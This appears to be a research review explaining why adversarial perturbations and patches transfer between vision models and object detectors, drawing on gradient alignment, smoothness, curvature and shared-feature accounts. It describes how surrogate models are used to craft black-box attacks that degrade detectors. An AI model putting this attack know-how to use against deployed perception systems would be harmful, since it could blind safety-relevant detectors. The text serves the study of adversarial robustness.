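| Patches | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | SSD (ResNet-50) | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
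|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 66.0 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| Random noise | 64.7 | 65.8 | 47.2 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| Made with Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 39.8 | 62.0 | 46.4 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| Made with Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 60.7 | 36.2 | 46.5 | 47.1 | 48.3 |
| Made with SSD (ResNet-50) | 64.3 | 65.4 | 27.9 | 46.5 | 49.1 |
| Made with YOLOv2 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 46.6 | 22.3 | 45.6 |
| Made with YOLOv3 | 64.5 | 64.7 | 46.5 | 39.9 | 33.3 |

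Patches transferred almost not at all between single-stage and two-stage detectors. Across all eight detectors, patches made with one type lowered the mAP of the other by at most 2.1 points, and in a few cases mAP rose slightly. Noise alone changed mAP by similar amounts. Patches transferred better between similar detectors, but still only modestly. Applying the same formula to these scores gives a transferred share of 24% from YOLOv3 to YOLOv2 and 25% in the other direction. Between the two versions of Faster R-CNN in the table, the shares were 13% and 16%.

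Sharing a backbone design made little difference to transfer. Faster R-CNN and SSD both used a ResNet-50 in this test, yet the transferred share was about 4% from Faster R-CNN to SSD and 2% in the other direction. Chow and colleagues expected attacks that corrupted a backbone's features to transfer between detectors with the same backbone. Li and colleagues instead optimised the scores and boxes of the region proposals in Faster R-CNN and of the final detections in SSD. Two detectors can compute scores and boxes from similar features in very different ways.

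These faint patches give a cleaner measurement than a replaced background. The noise control caused almost no damage, so there is hardly any background loss to subtract and the choice of baseline matters little. But the attack was much weaker, because each patch could change pixels only slightly and was made for one image, whereas the patterns on the screen were unrestricted and had to work on thousands of images. Detector type alone therefore can't explain the near absence of transfer in 2018, since the digital patterns of Lian and colleagues did transfer between Faster R-CNN and the YOLO models.

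### Patches on clothing and the direction of transfer

In newer work on patches worn by people, Huang and colleagues found that transfer between two detectors can depend strongly on which one the patch was optimised against. Their patches are on the object itself, so these aren't background attacks, but they tested the same kinds of detectors. They simulated people in patterned clothing, using images from roadside cameras as backgrounds, and optimised each pattern against one of five detectors.

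Huang and colleagues report that patches made with YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 3.81% to 29.90% of cases. Against Deformable DETR, these patches succeeded in 16.19% to 61.90% of cases, depending on the YOLO model. Patches made with Deformable DETR succeeded against YOLO models in 74.10% to 74.67% of cases. The highest rate they highlight within the YOLO family was 87.05%, for a patch made with YOLOv5 and tested on YOLOv2. They attribute the weak and uneven transfer to differences in architecture and training objectives.

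The unoptimised patches provide a baseline for judging transfer. White, grey and noise patches had success rates of 4.76% to 6.29% against Faster R-CNN at overlap cut-offs up to 0.5. If the conditions were the same, a rate of 3.81% means that the optimisation contributed nothing. Against YOLOv2, the unoptimised patches had success rates of 13% to 17%. The rate of about 74% from Deformable DETR to YOLO models is far higher, so it is much stronger evidence of transfer.

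The same paper reports much higher success rates against Faster R-CNN in a comparison with seven earlier attacks. There, the new patch, also made with YOLOv2, succeeded in 76.62% to 79.24% of cases at the same overlap cut-offs, more than twice the highest rate in the cross-detector test. The test conditions may have differed, but until the discrepancy is explained, neither result is a reliable estimate of transfer from YOLO models to Faster R-CNN.

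Huang and colleagues tested the YOLOv2 patch on newer YOLO detectors. Recall was 63.8% for YOLOv8n and 67.1% for YOLOv10n, but 92.4% for YOLOv12n, whose backbone uses attention. The seven earlier patches left YOLOv12n's recall between 92.6% and 98.3%, so the new patch was barely more effective than the best of them. The comparison didn't include a white or noise patch for these newer detectors, so we can't tell how much of the lower recall for YOLOv8n and YOLOv10n came from covering the person and how much from the optimisation.

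## Why one network's gradient can raise another network's loss

For a single small step, the transferred share in theory equals the cosine of the angle between the two networks' input gradients.

### One small step

Let gₛ be the surrogate's input gradient on an image and gₜ the target's. If the attacker adds a change δ to the image, and δ is small enough for the target's loss to respond linearly, the loss rises by about δ · gₜ. This is the sum, over all pixel values, of the change to each value times the target's derivative for that value.

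The attacker doesn't know gₜ, so the step follows the surrogate's gradient instead: δ = ε · gₛ/‖gₛ‖. Here ‖gₛ‖ is the length of the gradient, and ε is the length of the whole change rather than a cap on each pixel value. The target's loss then rises by

ΔLₜ ≈ ε · ‖gₜ‖ · cos(gₛ, gₜ)

The cosine is the gradient alignment of the two models. It is 1 if their gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. An attacker who has the target's gradient gets a cosine of 1 and raises the loss by ε · ‖gₜ‖, the most possible for a step of this length. The black-box gain is therefore the white-box gain multiplied by the gradient alignment.

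Suppose the surrogate's gradient is (0.3, −0.02, 0.1), as in the earlier examples, and the target's is (0.1, 0.2, 0.2). Their alignment is 0.48. A step of length 0.01 along the target's own gradient would raise its loss by 0.003, and a step of the same length along the surrogate's gradient would raise it by about 0.0015.

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by the same amount, so its formula is slightly different:

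ΔLₜ ≈ ε · ‖gₜ‖₁ · (2p − 1)

In this version, ε is again the cap on the change to each pixel value, ‖gₜ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the target's derivatives, and p is the share of that sum on which the two gradients have the same sign. In the example, the signs agree on the first and third values, which contribute 0.3 out of a total of 0.5. So p is 0.6, and the black-box gain is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 of the white-box gain. The black-box gain is zero when p is 0.5 and 5% of the white-box gain when p is 0.525.

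A cosine is the same in both directions, so the calculation predicts the same transferred share from either network to the other, even if one suffers much more damage. Some detector results fit this. The shares were almost equal in the two directions between YOLOv5x and Cascade R-CNN, and between YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 for faint patches. For the first pair, the damage beyond noise was 0.026 mAP in one direction and 0.085 in the other. But these are only a few pairs, mAP is not a loss, and replacing a background is not a small step. TOOD's share was also above 100%, while a cosine cannot exceed 1.

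### Why a slight alignment can be enough

Gradients of different networks are usually far from parallel, but the black-box gain can still matter because images have so many pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and two random directions in a space of that size are almost perpendicular. Their cosine is typically about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026, in magnitude and is as likely to be negative as positive. A cosine of 0.05 is about 19 times larger than that.

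If an attack changes every value by 8/255, the change has a length of 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2. If the cosine between this change and the target's gradient gₜ is 0.05, the change moves the image 12.2 × 0.05, or about 0.61, along that gradient. The attack succeeds if the target makes a mistake once the image has moved 0.5 in that direction. The values 0.05 and 0.5 are illustrative, not measured.

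Random noise of the same strength would have a component of only about 0.03, and it would point the wrong way half the time. To reach 0.5, noise would have to change each value by half the range from black to white. This is why noise was nearly harmless in the experiments with faint patches.

In this example, a white-box attack needs a change of length 0.5, about 4% of the length available. The transferred attack works because the budget is much larger than this, and it would fail with a tighter one. *FlyHack* (2026) found a similar effect in 50 models of the fly's visual system and six convolutional networks. When each perturbation was scaled down to the minimum its source model required, the transfer rate was 0.15 between fly models and 0.29 between convolutional networks of the same size. With a fixed perturbation budget, the rates were 0.61 and 0.50.

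The faint patches of Li and colleagues may have transferred poorly partly because the attack stopped as soon as the surrogate had no correct candidates left, leaving the patches with little extra strength to fool a second detector.

### Gradients confined to the background

For a background attack, the mask M removes the object's pixels from the surrogate's gradient. The same algebra then gives

ΔLₜ ≈ ε · ‖M ⊙ gₜ‖ · cos(M ⊙ gₛ, M ⊙ gₜ)

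This is a derivation, not an experimental result. It implies that a small background attack transfers only if both networks are sensitive to the background and their sensitivities have similar directions. The attack would not transfer between two detectors that both relied heavily on the background but responded to different patterns in it.

The cosine between two networks' gradients over the whole image can be a poor guide to whether a background attack will transfer. Suppose that 80% of each gradient's squared length lies on the object and 20% on the background. The overall cosine is then 0.8 times the cosine on the object plus 0.2 times the cosine on the background. If the cosine is 0.1 on the object and 0 on the background, the overall cosine is 0.08. An attack on the whole image would have some effect on the target network, but a background attack would have none.

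*TESSER* (2025), a method for making transferable attacks with vision transformers, assumes that gradients align better across models on informative parts of an image, such as the foreground object, than on the background. If this is also true of detectors, background attacks should transfer worse than attacks on the whole image. But the paper uses this assumption as a premise in a theoretical argument about classifiers, so it isn't evidence that the same holds for detectors.

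The masked formula can also help explain why background patches barely transferred between single-stage and two-stage detectors in 2018. Both types lost much of their accuracy to patches made with their own gradients, so both were sensitive to the background, and low gradient alignment is the more likely cause. Li and colleagues also placed each patch where the surrogate's gradient was strongest, and the target may have been less sensitive there.

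The formula fails when an attacker replaces the whole background. If a background pixel goes from 0.2 to 0.9, the change is 22 times as large as 8/255, and the gradient on the original photograph is a poor guide to the loss after a change that large. The formula can still describe each step of the optimisation. Once an unoptimised pattern is in place, how much each small adjustment raises the target's loss depends on how closely the two networks' gradients align on the composite image. Together, these adjustments produce the damage that optimisation adds. The rest of the damage comes from replacing the normal background with the unoptimised pattern, and it does not depend on either network's gradient.

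### Three factors in transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *On the Intriguing Connections of Regularization, Input Gradients and Transferability*, published the calculation for a whole image and tested it on two-class classifiers. They presented the final version, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, at USENIX Security in 2019. Earlier researchers had used the cosine as a practical measure of transfer, and the calculation gave a reason why it should work.

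The final version identifies three factors. The size of the target's input gradient limits what an attack from any surrogate can achieve. Gradient alignment determines how close the surrogate's gradient can come to that limit. The last factor is the variability of the surrogate's loss, which Demontis and colleagues measured by training the surrogate on ten different training sets. If the loss around an image varies greatly between the trained surrogates, an attack on one may depend on details that other networks don't share.

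Their main test used 784-pixel images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9. The models included support vector machines, logistic regression, small neural networks and random forests. For each learning method, they compared a strongly regularised model with a weakly regularised one. Regularisation is a training penalty that favours simpler, smoother functions and usually makes the input gradients smaller.

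Strongly regularised targets were harder to fool, and strongly regularised surrogates produced attacks that transferred better. Both differences were statistically significant for each learning method. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did nearly as well as those trained on all of it, so an attacker may need only a small sample resembling the target's training data.

Gradient alignment correlated significantly with the ratio of the target's error rate under the black-box attack to its error rate under the white-box attack. This ratio is close to the quantity in the derivation, but it uses error rates instead of losses. Alignment also correlated with the similarity between the perturbations made against the two models. A second test, on Android malware, confirmed the main findings. The models in that test used 5,000 yes-or-no features of an app, and the attacker could add up to 30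 of them to hide a malicious app.

This is good evidence that alignment is useful for comparing surrogates. However, the models were tiny compared with typical object detectors, and an attacker can't compute alignment without the target's gradients.

Random forests show that gradient alignment isn't necessary for transfer. A forest combines many decision trees, each of which compares features with fixed thresholds. Its output is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Yet small perturbations made with other models fooled forests that classified digits. In one tree, the decision depended on whether one pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. In the malware test, where the attack changed only a few features, the forests were much more robust.

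An attack computed on a surrogate can also do more harm than a white-box attack on the target itself. Demontis and colleagues found this in some of their tests with corrupted training data. They attribute it to the smoothness of the surrogate, which can lead the optimisation to a better solution than the target's own uneven loss would. This might also explain why the pattern made with Cascade R-CNN harmed TOOD more than the pattern made with TOOD did. The explanation only applies to attacks that take many steps, because a single small step along the target's gradient already raises the target's loss more than any other step of that length.

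### Gradient size and asymmetric transfer

Alignment is symmetric, so it can't by itself explain why attacks transfer better in one direction between two networks than in the other. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, investigated gradient size as a cause. They trained pairs of LeNets, small convolutional networks, on handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair had the same architecture and initial parameters, but training gave their input gradients different lengths. These were gradients of the probability of the correct class, not of the loss.

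The table gives the average transfer rates for ten pairs at each setting.

| Gradient lengths | From the smaller-gradient network to the larger | From the larger-gradient network to the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| 0.1 and 1.0 | 83.4% | 56.0% |
| 0.1 and 3.0 | 78.3% | 27.8% |
| 0.1 and 5.0 | 75.7% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 and 7.0 | 76.8% | 14.3% |

In all but the first row, the network with larger gradients was much easier to fool with a transferred attack, as the formula predicts. The formula doesn't fully explain the last column, though. The target's gradient length is always 0.1 there, so the transfer rate should stay the same unless alignment changes, but it fell from 82.3% to 14.3%.

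A drop in alignment could explain both columns. If the two gradients became less aligned as one of them grew, the attack on the network with the smaller gradient would weaken. In the other direction, the target's growing gradient would offset the lower alignment and keep the rate roughly constant. Adam and colleagues didn't measure the cosines in this test, so this is a conjecture.

Small gradients also don't guarantee robustness, because a network's loss can be very flat at a correctly classified image and steep a short distance away. For example, if a two-class classifier's raw score favours the correct class by 10, its loss is about 0.000045, and the slope of the loss with respect to that score has about the same magnitude. An attack that lowers the score by 11 makes the classifier choose the wrong class. A linear estimate based on the initial slope predicts that the loss will rise by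 0.0005, but it actually rises by about 1.3.

Adam and colleagues warn that small gradients can make a network seem more robust than it is, because weak attacks fail. Demontis and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking the raw score, which doesn't flatten out. In the two-class example, flattening multiplies every derivative by the same small number, which shortens the gradient without changing its direction. The cosine therefore stays the same, and the sign method can still follow the gradient unless the computer rounds it to zero.

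### Networks with opposed gradients

Adam and colleagues also controlled the alignment by training pairs of networks to classify digits while pushing their gradients towards being parallel, perpendicular or opposite. The two networks in each pair had gradients of similar length. Without this pressure, the mean cosine between the gradients was 0.21 and 27–31% of the attacks transferred. Perpendicular training lowered the cosine to 0.002 and the transfer rate to 12–13%. Parallel training raised the transfer rate to 72–74%.

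This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experiment changed alignment and transfer changed with it. The training may also have changed other properties of the networks, but the results in these three cases match the first-order argument well.

The networks with opposite gradients had a mean cosine of about −0.9 between their gradients, so a step that raised one network's loss should have lowered the other's. Instead, 44% to 49% of the attacks transferred, more than between networks trained normally. A different attack, by Carlini and Wagner, produced the same pattern. It transferred 46% to 49% of the time between networks with opposite gradients and under 5% of the time between networks trained normally.

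Adam and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that the gradients weren't perfectly opposite, but at a cosine of −0.9, a small step still shouldn't have raised the target's loss. The second, which is more convincing, is that a large step may carry the image over a peak in the target's confidence and down the far side. If the target is already almost certain of the correct class, the image lies near such a peak, and confidence can soon fall in both directions along a line. Opposite gradients lie on the same line, so both networks may still be vulnerable along it. The perturbation budget was unusually large, at 1.0 per pixel value, so a step could easily overshoot the peak.

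### Curvature and the size of the budget

Overshooting is an effect of curvature, which the first-order formula leaves out. Including it adds a second term:

ΔLₜ ≈ δ · gₜ + ½ · δᵀHₜδ

Hₜ, the matrix of the target's second derivatives, describes how the target's gradient changes with the image. Doubling δ doubles the first term but quadruples the second, so alignment at the original image becomes less informative as the budget grows. If gₜ has length 1 in the example with a step of length 12.2, the first term is 0.61, and a curvature of only −0.008 along the step would cancel it.

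Transfer also depends on the curvature of the surrogate's loss. In an attack with many steps, the surrogate's gradient may change direction after a short distance, and later steps then follow details of its loss that the target may not share. If the surrogate's loss is smoother, its gradient keeps roughly the same direction, so any initial alignment with the target's gradient can raise the target's loss over more steps.

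In adversarial training, a network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. Networks trained on weak adversarial examples are better surrogates than ordinary networks, but networks trained on strong ones are not. To explain this, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied how smoothness and alignment act together in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*. They found that weak adversarial examples make the loss much smoother and reduce alignment only a little, while stronger ones hardly improve smoothness further and keep reducing alignment.

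The table combines some of their measurements on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The surrogates are ResNet-18 networks trained in different ways, and the target is a normally trained VGG16. Alignment is the mean cosine on ordinary images, and the other columns give the share of attacks that succeeded at three budgets.

| Training of the surrogate | Alignment | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 | Success at 16/255 |
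|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 42.3% | 71.4% | 90.6% |
| Softened labels | 0.047 | 28–29% | 45–47% | 63–66% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 0.139 | 55.6% | 93.2% | 99.7% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.196 | 64.3% | 94.1% | 99.7% |

With standard training, the alignment was only 0.141, but 71.4% of attacks with a budget of 8/255 succeeded. That alignment is nearly eight times the typical cosine between two random directions for images of this size, which is about 0.018. Training with softened labels, which discourages a network from being too certain, cut the alignment by two thirds and made the attacks succeed much less often.

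The penalty on input gradients raised success from 71.4% to 93.2% but left alignment almost unchanged, so alignment at the original image can't explain the improvement. The penalty also made the surrogates smoother, and Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss, improved alignment as well. It clearly outperformed the gradient penalty at the smallest budget but had almost no advantage at the larger ones.

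The correlations across all the surrogates show a similar shift. For a ResNet-50 target on CIFAR-10, as the budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255, the correlation between alignment and success fell from 0.91 to 0.76, while the correlation between smoothness and success rose from 0.54 to 0.75. Alignment alone accounts for 83% of the variation in success at the small budget and 58% at the large one. Adding smoothness raises these figures to 91% and 88%.

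The shift is less clear on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, where the correlation with alignment for a DenseNet-121 target was between 0.85 and 0.86 at all three budgets. The CIFAR-10 surrogates shared one architecture and differed only in training, so their correlations don't directly show how well alignment would identify the best surrogate architecture.

Zhang and colleagues also adapt a theorem that gives a lower bound on the probability of transfer. The bound rises with gradient alignment and smoothness, which agrees with the experiments. But the bound uses the lowest alignment on any image, so a single image on which the two gradients conflict weakens the guarantee for every other image. The theorem supports the general relationship but is of little use for predicting actual success rates.

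### Alignment along the path of an attack

Most attacks take many steps, and the two networks' gradients change at each one. The gradients may be nearly perpendicular on the original image and aligned later, or the reverse. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) provides direct evidence that the later steps matter. It examines a technique that randomly resizes the image before computing each gradient. This technique helps some transferred attacks and harms others.

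The study ran ten-step attacks on 500 ImageNet photographs, using eight pairs of surrogate and target models, and recorded whether resizing changed the outcome for each photograph. In all eight pairs, whether the outcome changed had no clear association with alignment on the original photograph, but it had a modest association, about 0.22, with alignment averaged over the ten steps. For each pair as a whole, resizing changed the success rate in the same direction as it changed the average alignment over the ten steps.

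This seems to conflict with the strong correlations that Zhang and colleagues found using original images, but they compared surrogates, averaging over many images. *The Scissors Effect* compared individual images within a pair of models and tested only the effect of resizing. Average alignment can identify the better surrogate without predicting which images it will work on.

The convolutional networks in *FlyHack* are harder to explain. Pairs of networks of the same size had a mean alignment of −0.08, yet half of the attacks with a fixed budget transferred between them. Based on alignment on the original input, these attacks should have tended to help the target slightly. The mean covers only three pairs under four conditions, so one unusual pair could shift it considerably, and the networks processed visual motion rather than photographs. Even so, the result resembles the one for opposite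 gradients in the LeNet experiment, and curvature could explain both.

Theoretical results are harder to obtain for attacks that take many gradient steps. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) proves that, in attacks on models that process both images and text, one way of matching image features transfers better than a simpler one. The proof covers only a single gradient step and relies on an assumption about how the two models' gradients are related.

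Measuring alignment along the whole path partly restates the result, because the rise in the target's loss is the sum, over many tiny steps, of each step multiplied by the target's gradient at that point. Someone who knows the alignment and the gradient length at every step can therefore calculate the final loss, so high alignment along the path should be expected to go with success. In *The Scissors Effect*, the target's own margin in favour of the correct class, added up over the path, is even closer to being the outcome itself, and it had a stronger association with the outcome than alignment did, at 0.34.

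Alignment on the original image avoids this circularity because researchers can measure it before the attack begins. It predicts differences between surrogates well when the budget is small, and training networks to have perpendicular gradients reduces transfer. For a background attack, researchers could likewise compute the masked cosine between two detectors on ordinary photographs and compare it with the transferred share of faint background patches. The experiments described here measured alignment in classifiers and models of fly vision, so they don't show how large that cosine is. The calculation also doesn't explain why a ResNet-18 and a VGG16, with different architectures and separately trained parameters, have gradients nearly eight times better aligned than chance.

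## Why different networks share vulnerable directions

Separately trained networks probably have partly aligned gradients because they learn from the same data and often start from the same pretrained parameters. Researchers disagree about what the networks come to share. The proposed explanations lead to different predictions about transfer between architectures, and only some of them would apply to background attacks.

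### Near-linear behaviour

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixel values for each class, so its weights determine its gradients. Two linear classifiers trained on different samples of the same kind of image usually learn similar weights, so an attack on one usually works on the other. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposes that attacks also transfer between deep networks because each network roughly resembles the linear classifier that its training data would produce.

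Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They made adversarial images with a deep maxout network, which is built from linear pieces, and tested them on two shallow models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function network. The latter's response to each class fades with distance from a central point. When the deep network and the linear classifier both misclassified an image, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the radial basis function network, the figure was 54.3%.

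Two networks choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would agree 11% of the time. That baseline is probably too low, because networks favour some wrong answers. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave a maxout network pure noise, 45.3% of its false detections were 5s. If two networks had the same bias on adversarial images, they would agree at least 20% of the time by chance. The measured agreement is well above that, and it is higher for the linear model, as the explanation predicts.

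The team also averaged the outputs of twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds. The averaged output had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve networks and 87.9% when it targeted just one. That one network contributed only a twelfth of the average, so most of the others must have had the same weakness.

The linear explanation predicts that adversarial examples transfer well between any two architectures that respond almost linearly to small changes, however different their layers are. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the explanation's main assumption of near-linearity. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they compute different linear functions in different regions of the input space. The study found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that a path in the direction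 of the fast gradient sign method crosses more regions than a path in a random direction.

This refutes a strict version of the explanation, in which a single linear function covers the whole attack. It is weaker evidence against an approximate version, because neighbouring regions can have similar slopes, so the number of regions doesn't show how far the network departs from a straight line. For example, if a score rises with slopes of 1.0, 0.8 and 1.1 over three steps of length 1, it crosses two boundaries but still rises by 2.9, compared with 3.0 if the slope had stayed at 1.0.

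### Overlapping subspaces and nearby boundaries

If many different directions fool a network, some of them are likely to fool another network too. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, estimated how many there are by looking for perpendicular perturbations that each raise the loss enough to cause an error. Suppose an error requires only a fraction α of the rise that a full step along the gradient would give. The largest number of perpendicular directions that achieve this is

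k = 1/α²

rounded down, and never more than the number of pixel values. If an error needs 70% of the full rise, there are two such directions, for example one at 45° on each side of the gradient. If it needs only 20%, there are 25.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on digit images of 784 pixels, with perturbations of length up to 5. With two fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, they found an average of 44 directions that fooled the surrogate, of which about 25 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the surrogate in 99% of cases and the target in 89%. With two convolutional networks, an average of 15 directions fooled the surrogate and 2 transferred, and the mixtures fooled the surrogate in 80% of cases and the target in 63%.

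The number of directions depends partly on the size of the budget. All 44 perturbations are, by construction, partly aligned with the same gradient, and a linear classifier would also have dozens of them if the budget were large enough. One partly aligned gradient could therefore produce much of the overlap, so the result doesn't show that two networks share 25 separate weaknesses. Later directions are also harder to exploit. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found that the distance to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, grows with each dimension added to the subspace it examined, mostly over the first few.

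Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries. Along a neural network's own adversarial direction, its boundary was on average 1.64 from the original image, and a second network's boundary was about 0.32 from the first. A perturbation of length 5 therefore usually crosses both. When the second network had been adversarially trained, the gap was 0.63, which is still small compared with the length of the perturbation.

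In the adversarial direction, a small gap between boundaries is almost the same thing as transfer, so it can't explain transfer by itself. The boundaries were also close in random directions and along the line from one digit to the nearest digit of another class. The closeness along that line isn't very surprising, since two accurate classifiers must both put a boundary somewhere between a 3 and a 7. The measurements covered logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks, so the closeness isn't specific to one architecture. However, the gaps in adversarial directions were much larger when the support vector machine was the surrogate.

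### Accurate models whose attacks do not transfer

Tramèr and colleagues built a counterexample showing that two accurate but fragile models need not share their weaknesses. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pixel values, to tell 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of attacks transferred between them.

They then altered two pixels at the centre of every image. One pixel was positive and the other negative in 3s, while both had the same sign in 7s, so their product was negative for every 3 and positive for every 7. The quadratic model could use this product, but the linear model could not, because no weighted sum of the two pixels separates the classes.

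Small perturbations still fooled both models, but attacks no longer transferred. The usual gradient attack changed the shape of the digit and fooled only the linear model. To fool the quadratic model, an attacker had to reverse the sign of the product by flipping one of the two central pixels. An attacker could fool both models by combining the two perturbations.

This shows that training on the same images is not enough for transfer if two architectures learn different features from them. The example is artificial, but single-stage and two-stage detectors might also learn different features from the same backgrounds.

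### Predictive features that people do not use

Adversarial perturbations look like noise to people, but networks might learn from similar patterns in ordinary photographs. For example, a faint texture that nobody notices could be more common in pictures of cats than of dogs, and help a classifier tell them apart. The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* takes the existence of adversarial examples as strong evidence that networks generalise by using different features from those people use.

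Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They slightly perturbed a training image of, for example, a dog until a trained network classified it as another class, such as a cat, and then labelled the image "cat". They did this for a whole training set, choosing each image's wrong class at random, and trained a new network on the result. Nearly all the labels in this set look wrong to a person.

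The new network still classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The dogs labelled "cat" looked like dogs, so their visible content could not have taught the network to recognise cats. It must have learned from the perturbations, which therefore contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features because they help predict the class but a small perturbation can reverse them.

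If two networks learn the same non-robust features, an attack that changes those features should fool both. Architectures that learn these features better should be easier to fool with transferred attacks. Ilyas and colleagues found this relationship when they trained several architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. This is useful evidence about transfer between architectures, but architectures can differ in other ways that affect both how well they learn the features and how easily transferred attacks fool them.

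The experiment shows that some perturbations contain useful features, but others may not. In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial images that fooled one network but hardly transferred to others. Networks trained on these images with the wrong labels learned little that worked on ordinary photographs. This fits the idea that attacks transfer when they use shared features, but it also means that a network can have its own vulnerable directions, unrelated to the data.

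Non-robust features may also be less useful outside the kind of training that revealed them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Ang Li and colleagues, 2023) examined networks trained without class labels, for example to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, and found that non-robust features were much less useful to these networks than to ordinary classifiers. Such features may therefore be shortcuts for labelled classification rather than general properties of images, and attacks based on them might transfer poorly between networks trained in different ways.

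In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023) summarise earlier work, describing the features people can see as similar across models and the imperceptible ones as specific to each model, depending on its initial parameters, optimisation and architecture. They fine-tuned a surrogate model to match a second network's outputs, and attacks made with the surrogate then transferred better. The new perturbations contained more low-frequency patterns, which they associate with visible features.

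But the fine-tuning also made the surrogate smoother. The average length of a ResNet-50's input gradient on clean images fell from 0.056 to 0.032. Smoothness by itself helps attacks transfer, so the improvement can't all be credited to shared visible features. The two accounts can also both be true if networks share only some imperceptible features, which would be consistent with a gradient alignment of 0.14.

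### Features packed into overlapping directions

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. ResNet-18, for instance, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers. The drawback is interference, meaning that activating one feature also changes the values the network computes for others.

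Suppose that a network stores "dog", "cat" and "grass" as directions in a plane, at 0°, 90° and 120°. An image activates "dog" at 1, so the value for "dog" is 1 and the value for "cat" is 0. An attacker then adds 0.4 of "grass" without changing either animal. The value for "cat" rises by 0.4 × cos 30°, or 0.35, and the value for "dog" falls by 0.4 × cos 60°, or 0.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.45.

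In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on similar data develop similar interference between features, and so have similar weaknesses. Correlations in the training data influence which features receive overlapping directions. In their synthetic experiments, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the models' feature arrangements became more alike.

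They also derived the best attack from the arrangement of features and compared it with the perturbations found by an iterated gradient attack. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 when the network packed six classes into two dimensions and 0.92 when it packed 90 classes into 30 dimensions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the networks were linear. In a linear network, the predicted best attack is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, so a gradient attack should find it with or without superposition.

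The change in transfer rate is more informative, but it comes from small synthetic models. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted structure in attacks on vision transformers, after adding a narrow layer that forced the classes to overlap. They call superposition a sufficient but not a necessary cause of vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that in toy models, superposition and robustness each change when the other is changed. In ResNet18, a real network, the paper tests only how changing robustness affects superposition, because there was no method available for controlling superposition there.

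This explanation predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between architectures wherever the data lead to similar overlaps, even if the architectures use different kinds of layers. It doesn't predict how similar the overlaps in a ResNet and a transformer should be.

### Attacks on pixels and on internal representations

Two networks could respond to pixels in the same way while storing information differently. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) show this with a simple model in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. One network converts an image x into a list of internal values φ(x) and outputs w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. A second network stores Q⁻¹φ(x) instead and uses the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The transformations cancel, so both networks give the same output for every image.

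A change to the pixels therefore has the same effect on both networks, and their input gradients are identical. But if an attacker adds the same δ directly to each network's internal values, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation and δ is optimised against the first network, the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. With 512 internal values, the average size of this change is about 3.5% of the change in the first network.

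Gupta and colleagues compared attacks on pixels with attacks on internal values, using ten ResNet18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. They optimised one perturbation over 20 images of the same class to make the classifiers report a chosen wrong class. Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used to make them. Perturbations of internal values worked on the attacked networks but transferred little or not at all, except occasionally in the first layer, where the networks may have diverged less.

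This result fits the superposition account. A rotation changes the direction of every feature but leaves the angles between features unchanged, so two networks can have the same pattern of interference even when their internal values differ. Comparing those values one by one could miss the similarity that matters for an attack on pixels.

The simple model assumes that the networks give the same output for every possible image, including adversarial ones, so it already assumes much of what needs explaining about transfer. Real networks agree mainly on ordinary images. Suppose one network computes x₁ and another computes x₁ + 5x₂, and x₂ is zero in every natural image. They would agree on all natural images, but the cosine between their gradients would be only 0.20. Something in the data or the training must also make networks respond similarly to changes that natural images don't contain.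 The experiment can't show how far this similarity extends to other architectures, because all ten classifiers had the same one.

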